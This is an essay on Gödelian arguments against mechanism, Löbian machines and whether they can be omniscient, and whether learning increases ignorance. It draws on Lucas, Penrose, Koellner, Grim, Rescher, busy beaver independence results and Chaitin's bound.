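*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) argues that we are not machines. Any machine that does arithmetic corresponds to a formal system. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove but that, according to Lucas, we can see is true. He concludes that we can do something the machine can't, so we are not that machine. Adding the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences according to a rule is still a machine, and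 it has a Gödel sentence that the rule doesn't add.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist specifies a machine and Lucas then answers with its Gödel sentence. But to know that the sentence is true, he has to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's proof establishes only the conditional "if this machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", and a Löbian machine can prove that conditional about itself. Lucas conceded that there is "no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency.

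We have good reason to believe that many machines, including PA, are consistent. But the mechanist might specify the program that really does generate Lucas's mathematical knowledge. If Lucas could know that this program was consistent, he would know something that the program doesn't generate, which is impossible. So he can't know that its Gödel sentence is true. *The Unprovability of Consistency* adds that believing "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" isn't enough, because he must also know exactly which beliefs these are.

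Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, revived the argument in 1989. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) shows how much knowledge the argument requires. One example is the machine that adds the Riemann hypothesis to PA as an axiom. Kreisel showed that the hypothesis can be stated as a claim that every number passes a mechanical check. If the hypothesis were false, some number would fail the check, and PA could prove that it fails. So the machine is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was still open when Koellner wrote, so nobody knew then whether this machine was consistent. To recognize every consistent machine as consistent, we would have to know every truth of this form. No machine can list all these truths, so anyone who claims that we can know them has already assumed that we are not machines.

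Penrose later put the conclusion more cautiously, saying that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Koellner points out that a suitable version of this claim is provable. But a mechanist can accept it, because we might be using an algorithm we can't know to be sound.

Paul Benacerraf had already reached a similar conclusion in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). He accused Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. The machine can't derive its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules, but neither can Lucas. If Lucas has some informal argument for the sentence, we need a further reason to think that no machine could produce it. Benacerraf thought that Gödel's theorems refute only combinations of philosophical views, so we still have to decide which to give up. He allowed that he might be a Turing machine with "such a complex machine table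 (program) that I cannot ascertain what it is".

Carlson's theorem supports Benacerraf's suggestion that we could be machines without knowing which machines we are. The argument from D works however short the program is, so complexity isn't the obstacle. We could read the right program and understand every line, and still not know that it generates our knowledge.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. In a lecture of 1951 he argued that at least one of these is true:

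- The human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics.
- There are mathematical problems of a certain kind that no human proof could ever settle.

The problems he had in mind are Diophantine, meaning they concern whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. Koellner presents the argument using three sets of sentences. T contains the truths, K what an idealised human mind can prove, and F what a given machine proves. Everything in K is true. Suppose the mind is equivalent to a machine, so that K = F. By Gödel's theorem, some truth is missing from F, and its negation is missing too, because it is false. Neither sentence is in K, so no human proof can settle the question.

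Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", though he allowed that both parts might be true. He was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that every mathematical problem has a solution within our reach, but he didn't think he could prove either claim. He hoped that a better understanding of the paradoxes about truth and similar concepts would one day lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine.

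Koellner checks Gödel's claims in epistemic arithmetic with a truth predicate added. This system proves the disjunction, so he thinks Gödel was right about it, at least in some sense. But the results of Reinhardt and Carlson carry over to this system, so it can't prove that the mind is not a machine. Its axioms seem to cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, so their arguments would need a new assumption. A further argument Penrose gave in 1994 requires a stronger theory of truth, so this result doesn't cover it.

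Koellner grants the opponents of mechanism a very powerful mind. It never errs, and it knows even the logical truths that have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. If nobody can prove that such a mind surpasses every machine, assuming a weaker one won't help. But Koellner doubts that the idealisation makes sense. Those doubts apply to Gödel's disjunction too, because its proof assumes a mind that proves only truths, and real mathematicians make mistakes.

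Even if we can't *prove* which machine we are, we might find out in some other way. In a remark from 1972, Gödel said that a machine equivalent to our mathematical intuition might exist and even be "empirically discoverable", although we could not prove that it was equivalent. For example, scientists might study brains and find good evidence that a particular program was the right one. The results about K concern mathematical certainty, so they don't rule this out.

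### Minds that are not machines

Lucas assumes that the mind is a machine and derives a contradiction. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), replies that a very similar contradiction arises without that assumption. If we add a predicate for "I know" to arithmetic, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not know G". G has the same form as the native's remark, and like the visitor to the island, I can prove it from premises I seem to know. So I should know G, but the same proof shows that I don't.

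This version of the knower paradox assumes only that knowledge is true and that I can come to know something by proving it from what I know. The paradox arises whether or not a program could list my knowledge. Lucas also assumes that I can learn that a Gödel sentence is true by following a proof. If this assumption leads to contradictions for every kind of mind, a contradiction that depends on it is not evidence against mechanism.

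A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the paradox might be about truth and have little to do with knowledge. If we replace "I know G" with "G is true and the sky is blue", the same reasoning shows that G is true but that "G is true and the sky is blue" is false, so the sky is not blue. Schwarz replied that this is partly why he is interested in similar problems about belief, since beliefs need not be true.

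His argument about belief uses Löb's theorem. Let C(P) mean that P follows in PA from sentences that I believe. Suppose first that a program lists my beliefs and that they are consistent with PA. C then satisfies the three conditions on provability, so Löb's theorem applies to it. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the example of 1 + 1 = 3. I would like to believe that this doesn't follow from my beliefs. But if I believed ¬C(1 + 1 = 3), my beliefs would imply C(1 + 1 = 3) → 1 + 1 = 3, and by Löb's theorem they would then imply 1 + 1 = 3.

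Schwarz then drops the assumption that a program lists my beliefs. He needed it only for the third condition, that if P follows from my beliefs, then it also follows from my beliefs that P follows from them. He argues that it is enough that whenever I believe something, I believe that I believe it. Strictly, I must also believe this about myself, which makes me what Smullyan calls a type 4 reasoner. The type 4 visitor to the island became inconsistent by assuming that he was consistent, and he did not have to be a machine for this to happen.

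Schwarz concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, and that no serious philosophical argument should rest on them. This conclusion is stronger than his paradoxes require. Epistemic arithmetic is a consistent theory of knowledge that avoids the knower paradox by treating K as an operator, to which the diagonal lemma doesn't apply. Someone using K this way can still reason about knowledge, as Koellner does, but can't form the self-referential sentence about K that Lucas would need.

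The same commenter found a gap in the argument about belief. Löb's theorem shows that I can't consistently believe a particular sentence of the extended language, ¬C(0 = 1). It doesn't follow that I can't consistently believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent", because I might believe this without believing the formal sentence. Schwarz accepted the point, though he still suspects there is a real paradox.

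## Can a Löbian machine be called omniscient?

A machine that can't tell which program generates its knowledge does not know everything. But a Löbian machine fits some weaker versions of the standard definition of "omniscient" quite well.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, omniscience is usually defined as knowing every true proposition. Most of the literature is about God, but the definition applies to anything that can know.

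Some philosophers add that an omniscient being believes nothing false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two definitions as equivalent, provided that nobody can believe the denial of something they know. This proviso fails for machines. An inconsistent machine proves every sentence, so if knowledge is true belief, it knows every truth it can express, but it also believes that 0 = S0. To avoid calling such a machine omniscient, we require an omniscient machine to believe every truth and no falsehood.

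PA proves no falsehood and could not have proved one, since neither its theorems nor the truths of arithmetic depend on how the world happens to be. Philosophers call a believer that can't be wrong *infallible*, so PA is infallible if its theorems count as its beliefs. Infallibility is much weaker than omniscience, because a believer can avoid error by having few beliefs. Robinson arithmetic is also infallible, but it doesn't even prove that no number is its own successor.

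### Weaker senses of the word

PA fails the full definition because its language has no sentences about the weather or the capital of France. PA has a better chance if we restrict the truths it has to know.

| What PA would have to know | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every true proposition | No | Its language is only about numbers |
| Every truth of arithmetic | No | No program lists all and only these truths |
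| Every truth about its own beliefs | No | It does not prove ¬□⊥ |
| Every logical consequence of its beliefs | Yes, given unlimited time | It can use all the rules of logic |
| Every true Σ1 sentence | Yes, given unlimited time | It can find an example and check it |

PA knows every truth of the form □P ("PA believes P") but no truth of the form ¬□P, because no consistent Löbian machine can prove that it cannot prove a particular sentence.

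PA can prove all the general laws about its knowledge, K. But those laws hold for every sentence, so they don't show whether PA knows a particular one.

The philosopher Arthur Prior described God's omniscience as knowing "everything about everything". PA has this kind of knowledge about properties of numbers that a calculation can check, because it can prove whether any given number has such a property. But it can prove that each number has a property and still be unable to prove that all numbers do, as happens with its own consistency.

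### Knowing all the consequences

Believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs is called *logical omniscience*, and it is a standard problem for formal theories of knowledge. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) explains that the classic theory represents a person's knowledge as a set of possible worlds, and the person knows whatever is true in all of them. Every logical truth is true in all of them, so the person knows every logical truth. The person also knows everything that follows from what they know. But a real person can know that 113 guests came to a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime.

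One response separates actual knowledge from potential knowledge, which a person could reach by reasoning for long enough. The separation is easy to make for a machine, whose actual beliefs at any time are the finitely many sentences it has printed. It has not yet printed most of their consequences. The formula □P means that the machine eventually prints P, so □ describes its potential beliefs, which include all the consequences.

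Hawke and colleagues think this response makes actual knowledge too weak, since anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late already knows, without further reasoning, that Jones is late. If a machine prints "p and q" days before it prints p, then by their standard it already knows p on those days, even though p is not yet in its printout.

They also think the response makes potential knowledge too strong, because reasoning can destroy knowledge. In their example, Beth knows one theorem because her tutor told her about it, and she wrongly believes another because her professor told her about it. When she works out that the two are inconsistent, she reasonably stops believing the first. She loses knowledge instead of learning that her professor was wrong. This can't happen to a Löbian machine, which is logically omniscient partly because it never withdraws a sentence it has printed. If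 it had Beth's beliefs, it would keep both theorems, derive a contradiction and print every sentence.

Allowing unlimited time is also a large concession, because although PA eventually prints every true Σ1 sentence, no program can calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any Σ1 sentence, a deadline by which PA would have printed it if it were true. We could then decide whether any given program halts by waiting until the deadline for the sentence expressing that it halts, and checking whether PA had printed it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

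### Why a consistent machine misses a truth

Like PA, any consistent machine that can express what it believes will fail to believe some truth about itself, whatever its axioms, if its beliefs satisfy the three Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions and the diagonal lemma. One such truth is ¬□⊥, the statement that the machine is consistent. This is also the self-trust statement for ⊥, so by Löb's theorem the machine could believe it only if it also believed ⊥, which would make it inconsistent.

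The machine therefore misses at least one truth, its own consistency. The proof doesn't assume that the machine is sound, so it also applies to PA + □⊥, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. The proof also doesn't assume that any program could list the machine's beliefs, so it covers reasoners much more powerful than a computer.

Some philosophers have proposed less demanding definitions of omniscience. Bruce Langtry's allows ignorance that does not come from a defect or limitation in the knower's own cognitive capacities. This definition does not excuse PA's ignorance of its own consistency. Although no consistent machine of its kind could believe in its own consistency, PA's ignorance does come from a limitation, because set theory has stronger axioms and proves that PA is consistent. We also can't call a machine omniscient for knowing as much as any sound machine could,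 because adding the missing truth as an axiom always gives a sound machine that knows more.

### A machine that believes itself omniscient

A Löbian machine believes that it believes every truth if and only if it believes that it is inconsistent. Believing that it believes every truth means believing P → □P for every sentence P. By definition, a Löbian machine already believes this for every Σ1 sentence. If it believes this for all sentences, including those of the form ¬□P, then it believes ¬□P → □¬□P for every P. This is negative introspection, which we have already seen leads to □⊥, the statement that the machine is inconsistent. Conversely, a machine that believes □⊥ also believes □P for every P, and therefore P → □P.

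The machine need not be inconsistent. PA + □⊥ is consistent, and it proves P → □P for every P. It does so for a poor reason, since it believes that it believes every sentence, true or false. It is also mistaken in believing that it believes every truth. Because it is consistent, ¬□⊥ is true of it, but it does not believe ¬□⊥. Only inconsistent Löbian machines are right to believe that they believe every truth, because they believe every sentence.

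The definition of omniscience also required having no false beliefs. A machine that believed this about itself would believe □P → P for every P, and by Löb's theorem it would then believe every P. So a consistent Löbian machine can believe that it believes every truth, but it can't also believe that all its beliefs are true.

The machine can't identify a truth that it does not believe, either. If it believed "P is true and I do not believe P", it would believe ¬□P, which no consistent Löbian machine does. PA can prove only that if PA is consistent, then its consistency is a truth that it does not believe.

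### Infinitely many premises

PA proves of each number that it does not code a proof of ⊥. The *ω-rule* allows ∀x A(x) to be inferred from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2), …, so adding it to PA would make it provable that no number codes a proof of ⊥. No computer could go through infinitely many premises, but we can still ask what an idealised reasoner with the rule would know.

Suppose the reasoner may apply the rule whenever PA proves all the premises, and then reason from the results in the ordinary way, but may not apply the rule again. This reasoner knows that PA is consistent, but not that it is consistent itself. Arithmetic has a formula for what the reasoner believes. This formula is more complicated than the one for provability in PA, but it satisfies the three conditions, so Löb's theorem applies. The American logician George Boolos showed that the logic of this stronger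 kind of provability is exactly GL. Allowing the reasoner any fixed number of rounds of the rule does not change this.

If there is no limit on the number of rounds, the reasoner proves every truth of arithmetic. We can write any sentence of arithmetic as a string of quantifiers followed by a condition that a calculation can check. If a true sentence has no quantifiers, PA can prove it by doing the calculation. A true sentence that begins with "there is an x" follows from one of its true instances. A true sentence that begins with "for every x" follows from all of its instances by the ω-rule. So the reasoner can start from the calculations and reach any true sentence by adding one quantifier at a time.

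This reasoner is consistent and omniscient about arithmetic. The proof above doesn't apply to it because it has no sentence that means "I am consistent". Its beliefs are exactly the truths of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines that set, so it can't express the fact that it knows anything.

If we give the reasoner a richer language, there are again truths it does not know. Second-order arithmetic, which describes sets of numbers as well as numbers, has a formula that means "provable in second-order arithmetic with unlimited use of the ω-rule". This kind of provability also obeys GL, so a reasoner who believes everything provable in this way does not believe in its own consistency. The earlier reasoner could know every arithmetical truth because its language was too poor to describe its beliefs and it used a rule that no computer could follow.

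### A 215-state machine

We can make a consistency statement more concrete by turning it into a question about a small Turing machine, a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, its current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

A Turing machine can search through all the proofs of the set theory ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine never halts, but ZFC can't prove that, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency. If ZFC is also sound, it can't prove that the machine halts, since that would be false, so ZFC can't settle whether the machine halts.

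BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smallest known machines of this kind over time. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described the earliest one listed in May 2016. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. Stefan O'Rear reduced this to 1,919 states the same month, and Andrew Wade had reached 432 by August 2025. The record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. People working with ChatGPT produced two of these four machines. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, which held the record in early November, and used Claude to help produce a computer-checked proof that it works.

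The machine has two symbols and 215 states, so its complete table of instructions has only 430 entries. But if ZFC is sound, no proof in ZFC settles whether the machine will halt.

The same ignorance extends to the values of specific numbers. BB(n), the nth *busy beaver* number, is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. If we knew the value of BB(215), we could run the 215-state machine for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would, and we would have proved that ZFC is consistent. PA can carry out this argument once it has the value as an axiom, so ZFC can't prove the value of BB(215), or of BB(n) for any larger n.

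The smallest n for which ZFC can't prove the value of BB(n) is at least 6, because researchers have proved the value of BB(5), and at most 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20, and that the corresponding n for PA is at most 10.

theHigherGeometer (2026) reported in November that someone using ChatGPT had found a 192-state machine that halts only if another set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. This does not lower the record for ZFC, because New Foundations is weaker and ZFC can prove it consistent. PA can't prove this, so PA doesn't settle whether the machine halts.

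PA, a Löbian machine, proves every true sentence of the form "this program halts", but only some true sentences of the form "this program never halts". If we call PA omniscient about programs that halt, we have to add that it is often ignorant about programs that don't.

### Marchal's modest machine

Marchal does not describe the Löbian machine as omniscient. He calls it modest, meaning that it believes □P → P only when it believes P. A machine can be modest in this sense without being aware of how little it knows. For example, PA + □⊥ is modest, but it believes that it believes every truth.

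In *Key Post 1, toward Church Thesis and Lobian machine*, a message to the Everything List, Marchal (2007) begins his argument for a more ordinary kind of modesty with functions that take a natural number and return a natural number. A universal machine can compute every computable function of this kind. Marchal calls a universal machine *secure* if each of its programs always finishes with an answer, and he proves that no universal machine is secure.

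Suppose that every program of a universal machine finishes on every input. We can list the programs and call the functions they compute f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. We can compute g by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding 1. Since the machine is universal, g must be on the list, say as fₖ. But then fₖ(k) = g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible for a number. If we allow programs that never finish, the contradiction disappears. The program for g is still on the list, but it gives no answer when we run it on its own number k.

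In a 2011 message, Marchal wrote that being complete for computation entails being incomplete in what one can know about what machines do. He considers this result easier to prove than Gödel's theorem, and says it implies Gödel's theorem once we translate statements about programs into arithmetic. Brent, another member of the list, quotes the message in his reply.

Take a sound machine, such as PA, and list the programs that it proves will answer on every input. Because the machine is sound, they all do. Define g from this list as before. The program for g also answers on every input, but it can't be on the list, so the machine does not prove that it always answers. This argument gives a truth that the machine does not prove, and it uses neither the diagonal lemma nor any sentence about the machine's consistency.

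Marchal adds that this result should make *us* modest. Church's thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute every function we can calculate by following explicit rules. He argues that either the thesis is false and our computers can't compute everything computable, or it is true and our knowledge of machines is incomplete. The incompleteness follows for a sound machine, but it follows for us only if a program could list what we can know. Church's thesis does not imply that such a program could exist, and Lucas would deny it.

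In 2008, in the same thread, Marchal linked a machine's knowledge that it is universal to knowledge of its own "relative insecurity". This fits what a Löbian machine proves about itself, namely that if it is consistent, there is a truth it does not believe. Marchal also claims that if we are machines, the laws of physics must be derivable from computer science, but none of these results depends on that claim.

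### Grim's case against omniscience

A Löbian machine is a poor candidate for omniscience, since it is only a program. In *Problems with Omniscience*, the philosopher Patrick Grim argues that nothing could be omniscient. He insists that omniscience requires knowing all truths, so knowing only those of a limited kind, such as the true Σ1 sentences, would not count.

The simplest of his arguments is the Divine Liar. For any supposedly omniscient X, consider the sentence

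(1) X does not believe that (1) is true.

If (1) is true, X fails to believe a truth. If it is false, X believes a falsehood. Either way, X is not omniscient.

The common response that sentences like (1) are meaningless, or do not express anything that could be true or false, doesn't help a machine such as PA. If X is PA, the Gödel sentence G corresponds to (1), since PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, and G is as meaningful as any other statement about numbers. The response is still available for a being whose beliefs no formula of arithmetic can define. The reasoner with unlimited use of the ω-rule is such a being, so arithmetic has no sentence like (1) about it.

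Another response is to accept that (1) is true and treat it as a harmless exception. But if X is consistent and (1) is true, anyone but X can follow the argument and believe (1), so X would be ignorant of something that less knowledgeable people can know.

Grim also uses the knower paradox. Provability in PA avoids the paradox because PA does not prove that all its theorems are true. An omniscient being cannot avoid it this way, because everything the being knows is true and the being must know this too.

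For an omniscient being, "known" and "true" apply to exactly the same sentences, so the knower paradox becomes a version of Tarski's theorem about truth. One conclusion is that the language is limited rather than the being. It has a hierarchy of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences at lower levels. Neither the Divine Liar nor the knower sentence can arise, because both apply a predicate outside that range. Grim replies that the hierarchy gives up omniscience too, because if no notion of truth covers all the levels, we can't say that a being knows the truths at all of them.

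### There is no set of all truths

Grim's other main argument comes from set theory. Lembke (2012) traces its mathematical core to a paper Grim published in 1984. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), Grim examined what the work of Cantor and Gödel implies for omniscience.

Suppose there is a set T of all truths, and choose one truth t. For each subset S of T, it is either true that t belongs to S or true that t does not belong to S. Different subsets give different truths, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of T. But Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members, so T can't contain all the truths. Grim concludes that there is no set of all truths for an omniscient being to know.

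This argument does not rule out omniscience about arithmetic. It requires a separate truth for every subset of the set of truths. The true sentences of arithmetic form a countable set with uncountably many subsets, and arithmetic has no sentence about most of them. The argument therefore works only if there are more truths than there are sentences in any ordinary language.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied that a being could know every truth without there being a *set* of all truths. A similar argument shows that there is no set of all propositions, yet we can still say that every proposition is either true or false. Grim answers that his argument doesn't need sets. For any truths, such as those that some being knows, there are also truths about one or more of them. If we try to pair the original truths with the truths about them, some of the truths about them are always left over,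 so the original truths were not all the truths.

I find Plantinga's side of this exchange stronger.

Grim's conclusion, that for any truths there are further truths not among them, is a generalisation about all truths. He can state it only if such generalisations make sense, and if they do, so does the definition of omniscience.

Gary Mar proposed a different reply, using the set theory New Foundations, in which Cantor's theorem does not hold in its usual form. Grim objects that New Foundations has well-known technical drawbacks and that his argument doesn't need a theory of sets. The work behind the 192-state machine included a computer-checked proof that New Foundations is no stronger than a much better understood theory. The proof reduces doubts about the consistency of New Foundations, but it doesn't answer Grim's second objection. In *Grim Variations*, Lampert and Waldrop generalise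 both the argument from set theory and another based on truth, without taking a position on whether either succeeds.

Grim also considers changing the logic. He and Nicholas Rescher have studied collections so large that each part corresponds to its own member, which Cantor's theorem rules out for sets. To allow such collections, we would have to accept that some propositions are neither true nor false, or that some are both. Grim thinks this would do more damage, even to theology, than giving up omniscience.

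### What only Jones can know

Knowledge of oneself raises a further problem. In an example by Norman Kretzmann, Jones is in hospital with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital, but he doesn't realise that he is Jones or that he is in a hospital. When he recovers, he learns something that he would express as "I am in hospital". It seems that nobody else can know this, because anyone else who said "I am in hospital" would be talking about themselves. If so, an omniscient being would have to be Jones and, by the same reasoning, everyone else.

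Edward Wierenga suggests changing the definition of omniscience. Some propositions are true from one person's perspective at one time and false from another's. An omniscient being would have to know, for every perspective, which propositions are true from it, but would have to believe "I am in hospital" only if that were true from its own perspective. If Jones were in hospital, the being would know that the proposition is true for Jones without believing that it was in hospital itself.

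PA's beliefs don't raise this difficulty, because □P refers to PA only through a description of its program. But Carlson's machine is like Jones with the newspaper, because it can read its own program without knowing whose program it is. Jones may recover from his amnesia, but the machine can't come to know that the program is its own as long as it knows that its knowledge is true.

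## Can learning more leave the machine more ignorant?

The machines so far have had fixed axioms. Adding an axiom makes a machine believe more, but Marchal expected its ignorance to grow too. In November 2001 he told Wei Dai, another member of the Everything List, that we can bet that "if our knowledge grows our ignorance grows more". He based the bet on his hypothesis that we are machines and offered no proof. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher makes a similar claim about people in *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009), that the more we learn, the greater our ignorance is bound to become.

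Whether they are right depends on what we count as ignorance. For a Löbian machine, an obvious choice is the set of sentences it leaves undecided.

### A fixed stock of questions

Let T be a machine, and let T′ be the machine we get by adding axioms to T but no new symbols. Every proof in T is also a proof in T′, so T′ proves whatever T proves and refutes whatever T refutes. Adding axioms therefore never enlarges the set of undecided sentences, and adding an undecided sentence as an axiom always shrinks it.

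This argument uses no arithmetic, and it works for false axioms as well as true ones. But it assumes that the machine never withdraws a belief, so it doesn't apply to Beth, who gave up a theorem she knew because it clashed with her professor's mistake.

"Shrinks" here means that the new set is a proper subset of the old one. If T′ is consistent and includes Robinson arithmetic, both sets are infinite, so neither has fewer sentences than the other in the ordinary sense.

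There is no smallest step in learning, either. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, considers two theories, S and a strictly stronger T, each of which adds finitely many axioms to Robinson arithmetic. We can write each theory as a single sentence by joining its axioms with "and". Since S does not prove T, the theory S ∧ ¬T is consistent, so it leaves some sentence R undecided. Now let U be the sentence

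T ∨ (S ∧ R).

T proves U, and U proves S. But U does not prove T, because otherwise S ∧ ¬T would refute R. And S does not prove U, because otherwise S ∧ ¬T would prove R. So U lies strictly between S and T. Repeating the construction gives infinitely many theories between them.

### What the machine learns about its limits

Adding induction to Robinson arithmetic gives PA, which can prove conditional statements about its own limits, such as "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am consistent". Marchal calls this "a sort of humility principle".

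PA can also prove unconditionally that Robinson arithmetic is consistent and so does not prove its own Gödel sentence. After learning induction, the machine can therefore prove that it previously could not prove a particular sentence. A consistent Löbian machine can never prove that there is a sentence it cannot prove now.

PA is less ignorant than Robinson arithmetic, because every sentence PA leaves undecided is also undecided in Robinson arithmetic. PA also proves more about its own limits, so if we measured ignorance by how many of its own limits a machine can describe, we would wrongly rank PA as the more ignorant of the two.

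Rescher thinks that "there are some things that we do not know" is as secure as any knowledge we have, although we can't name a particular fact and add that we don't know it. A consistent Löbian machine can't prove even the general statement about itself, because to prove that there is some sentence it does not prove, it would have to prove its own consistency.

### One consistency statement after another

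Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ with the axiom that T₀ is consistent, T₂ be T₁ with the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. Each theory after T₀ settles a question that the one before it could not, namely whether that earlier theory is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, none of them proves its own consistency.

We can write these consistency statements in the language of GL, with □ still meaning provability in PA. T₁ adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA, so it is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥. The consistency of T₁ is therefore ¬□□⊥. Similarly, the consistency of T₂ is ¬□□□⊥, and the statement for each further theory has one more box.

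PA could already express ¬□□⊥ and left it undecided, so T₁ has not exchanged an old question for a new one. It settles a question that PA left open and adds no new open questions. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some questions will always remain open, but not that their number will grow.

On another measure, learning more doesn't change the machine's ignorance at all. By Solovay's theorems, PA, T₁ and ZF are all unable to prove the same general truths about their own provability. Marchal wrote to Wei Dai that our necessary ignorance has "some invariant geometry", and Solovay's result is one way to make that precise.

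The sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can be extended further. *The Unprovability of Consistency* starts from ZFC and explains that we can combine all these theories into one, called T_ω. A program can still list its axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies again, and we can add an axiom saying that T_ω is consistent to get T_(ω+1). We can continue through the infinite ordinals until we reach the Church–Kleene ordinal, where no program can list the axioms of all the earlier theories together.

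In 1939, Alan Turing showed that for every true sentence of the form "every number passes this check", one of these sequences leads to a theory that proves it. The result depends on how we describe the theories, so it doesn't give us a method for discovering such truths. A simplified version shows why.

Suppose that every number passes some check, but PA can't prove this. We write a program that lists PA's axioms one at a time. Before listing the nth axiom, the program tests whether n passes the check, and if n fails, it also lists 0 = S0 as an axiom. Since every number passes, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. We then add to PA the statement that the axioms this program lists are consistent. The enlarged theory proves that every number passes, because any failure would make the listed axioms inconsistent.

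The added statement is true, and it expresses the consistency of PA under an unusual description. But to know that the description fits PA, we must already know that every number passes the check. Turing himself hid the check in the description of an infinite sequence of theories, and his construction reaches the desired sentence at stage ω + 1.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the result to every truth of arithmetic. He added stronger axioms at each stage, called *uniform reflection*. For every formula A(x), the new theory has the axiom

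∀x (□A(x) → A(x)),

where □ means provability in the theory before it. With these axioms, a theory that proves "PA proves A of each number" can conclude that A holds of every number. PA can't always take this step, and its own consistency is an example. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) gives two new proofs of his result and reports that his construction needs no more than ω^(ω^(ω+1)) stages. Feferman's proof, like Turing's, uses non-standard descriptions of the axioms.

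Neither result gives us a mechanical way to find all truths, because a program that could choose the right descriptions could list all the truths of arithmetic, which no program can do. Feferman also showed that there are single paths through the descriptions along which the theories together prove every arithmetical truth. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no such path is even Σ¹₁ definable, so we can't define one with a condition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that…", followed by a formula of arithmetic that mentions the set. Feferman stressed that his results have limited significance for what we can know.

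### New concepts bring new questions

The argument that learning shrinks the undecided set assumed a fixed language. But learners also acquire concepts, which let them ask new questions. Suppose a machine can pose 10 questions and answers 8 of them. It then learns some new axioms and a concept that lets it pose 30 more questions.

| Questions | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
| The original 10 | 8 | 10 |
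| The 30 new ones | Not yet expressible | 10 |
| All that the machine can pose | 8 of 10 | 20 of 40 |

The machine can now answer every question on the original list, including the 2 it couldn't answer before. But among all the questions it can pose at the time, the number it can't answer has risen from 2 to 20, or from 20% to 50%.

The same thing happens when a machine moves from Presburger arithmetic, which lacks multiplication, to PA. It keeps all its earlier answers but goes from having no undecided sentences to having infinitely many.

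We could reply that the machine was already ignorant about multiplication. Rescher gives the example of Julius Caesar, who could not have known that his sword contained tungsten because nobody at the time had the concept of tungsten. If ignorance means not knowing some truth, Caesar was already ignorant of this one, and acquiring the concept would not have made him more ignorant. If it means being unable to answer a question one can ask, he would have become ignorant only once he had the concept and could ask whether his sword contained tungsten.

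In *Ignorance*, a review of Rescher's book, van Woudenberg points out that Rescher uses both definitions. The claim that ignorance grows fits the one about questions. Rescher's "Principle of Question Propagation" holds that answering scientific questions always leads to further unanswered questions. Van Woudenberg takes this to imply that the number of unanswered questions will grow. But since each answer also removes a question, the number grows only if each answer adds, on average, more than one question that remains open.

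Van Woudenberg also objects that an unanswered question need not be unanswerable. The same distinction applies to machines. PA can't decide the Paris–Harrington statement, but set theory proves it.

Rescher argues that we can't measure ignorance as a whole because we can't survey what we don't know. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that ignorance grows, unless he means only that we become aware of more of it. He accepts that some finite fields are exceptions because a person could know everything about them, such as the contents of Boston's 1995 telephone directory. Presburger arithmetic is also an exception, even though it has infinitely many questions.

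### Chaitin's bound

In 1974 the American mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a limit on what a machine can prove about the *complexity* of strings of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. Most strings of a million digits have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

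Chaitin proved that for every consistent machine that includes Robinson arithmetic, there is a number L such that the machine can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. The proof uses a program that searches the machine's proofs for one showing that some string has complexity greater than k, and then prints that string. The program contains a description of the machine and the number k. As k increases, the program gets longer only because k has more digits, so for some large k the program is shorter than k. If this program found such a proof, it would print a string that the machine had proved no program that short can print. The machine could also prove that the program prints the string, so it would contradict itself. A consistent machine therefore has no such proof, and we can take this k as L.

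*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) puts L at roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the machine's theorems. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates L for Turing machines, assuming that the search takes 10,000 instructions, doubling a number takes 10, and the average instruction has length 10. A program that doubles k times to reach 2ᵏ and then searches has a length of about 100,000 + 100k. This is less than 2ᵏ once k reaches 17, so L is at most 2¹⁷, or 131,072.

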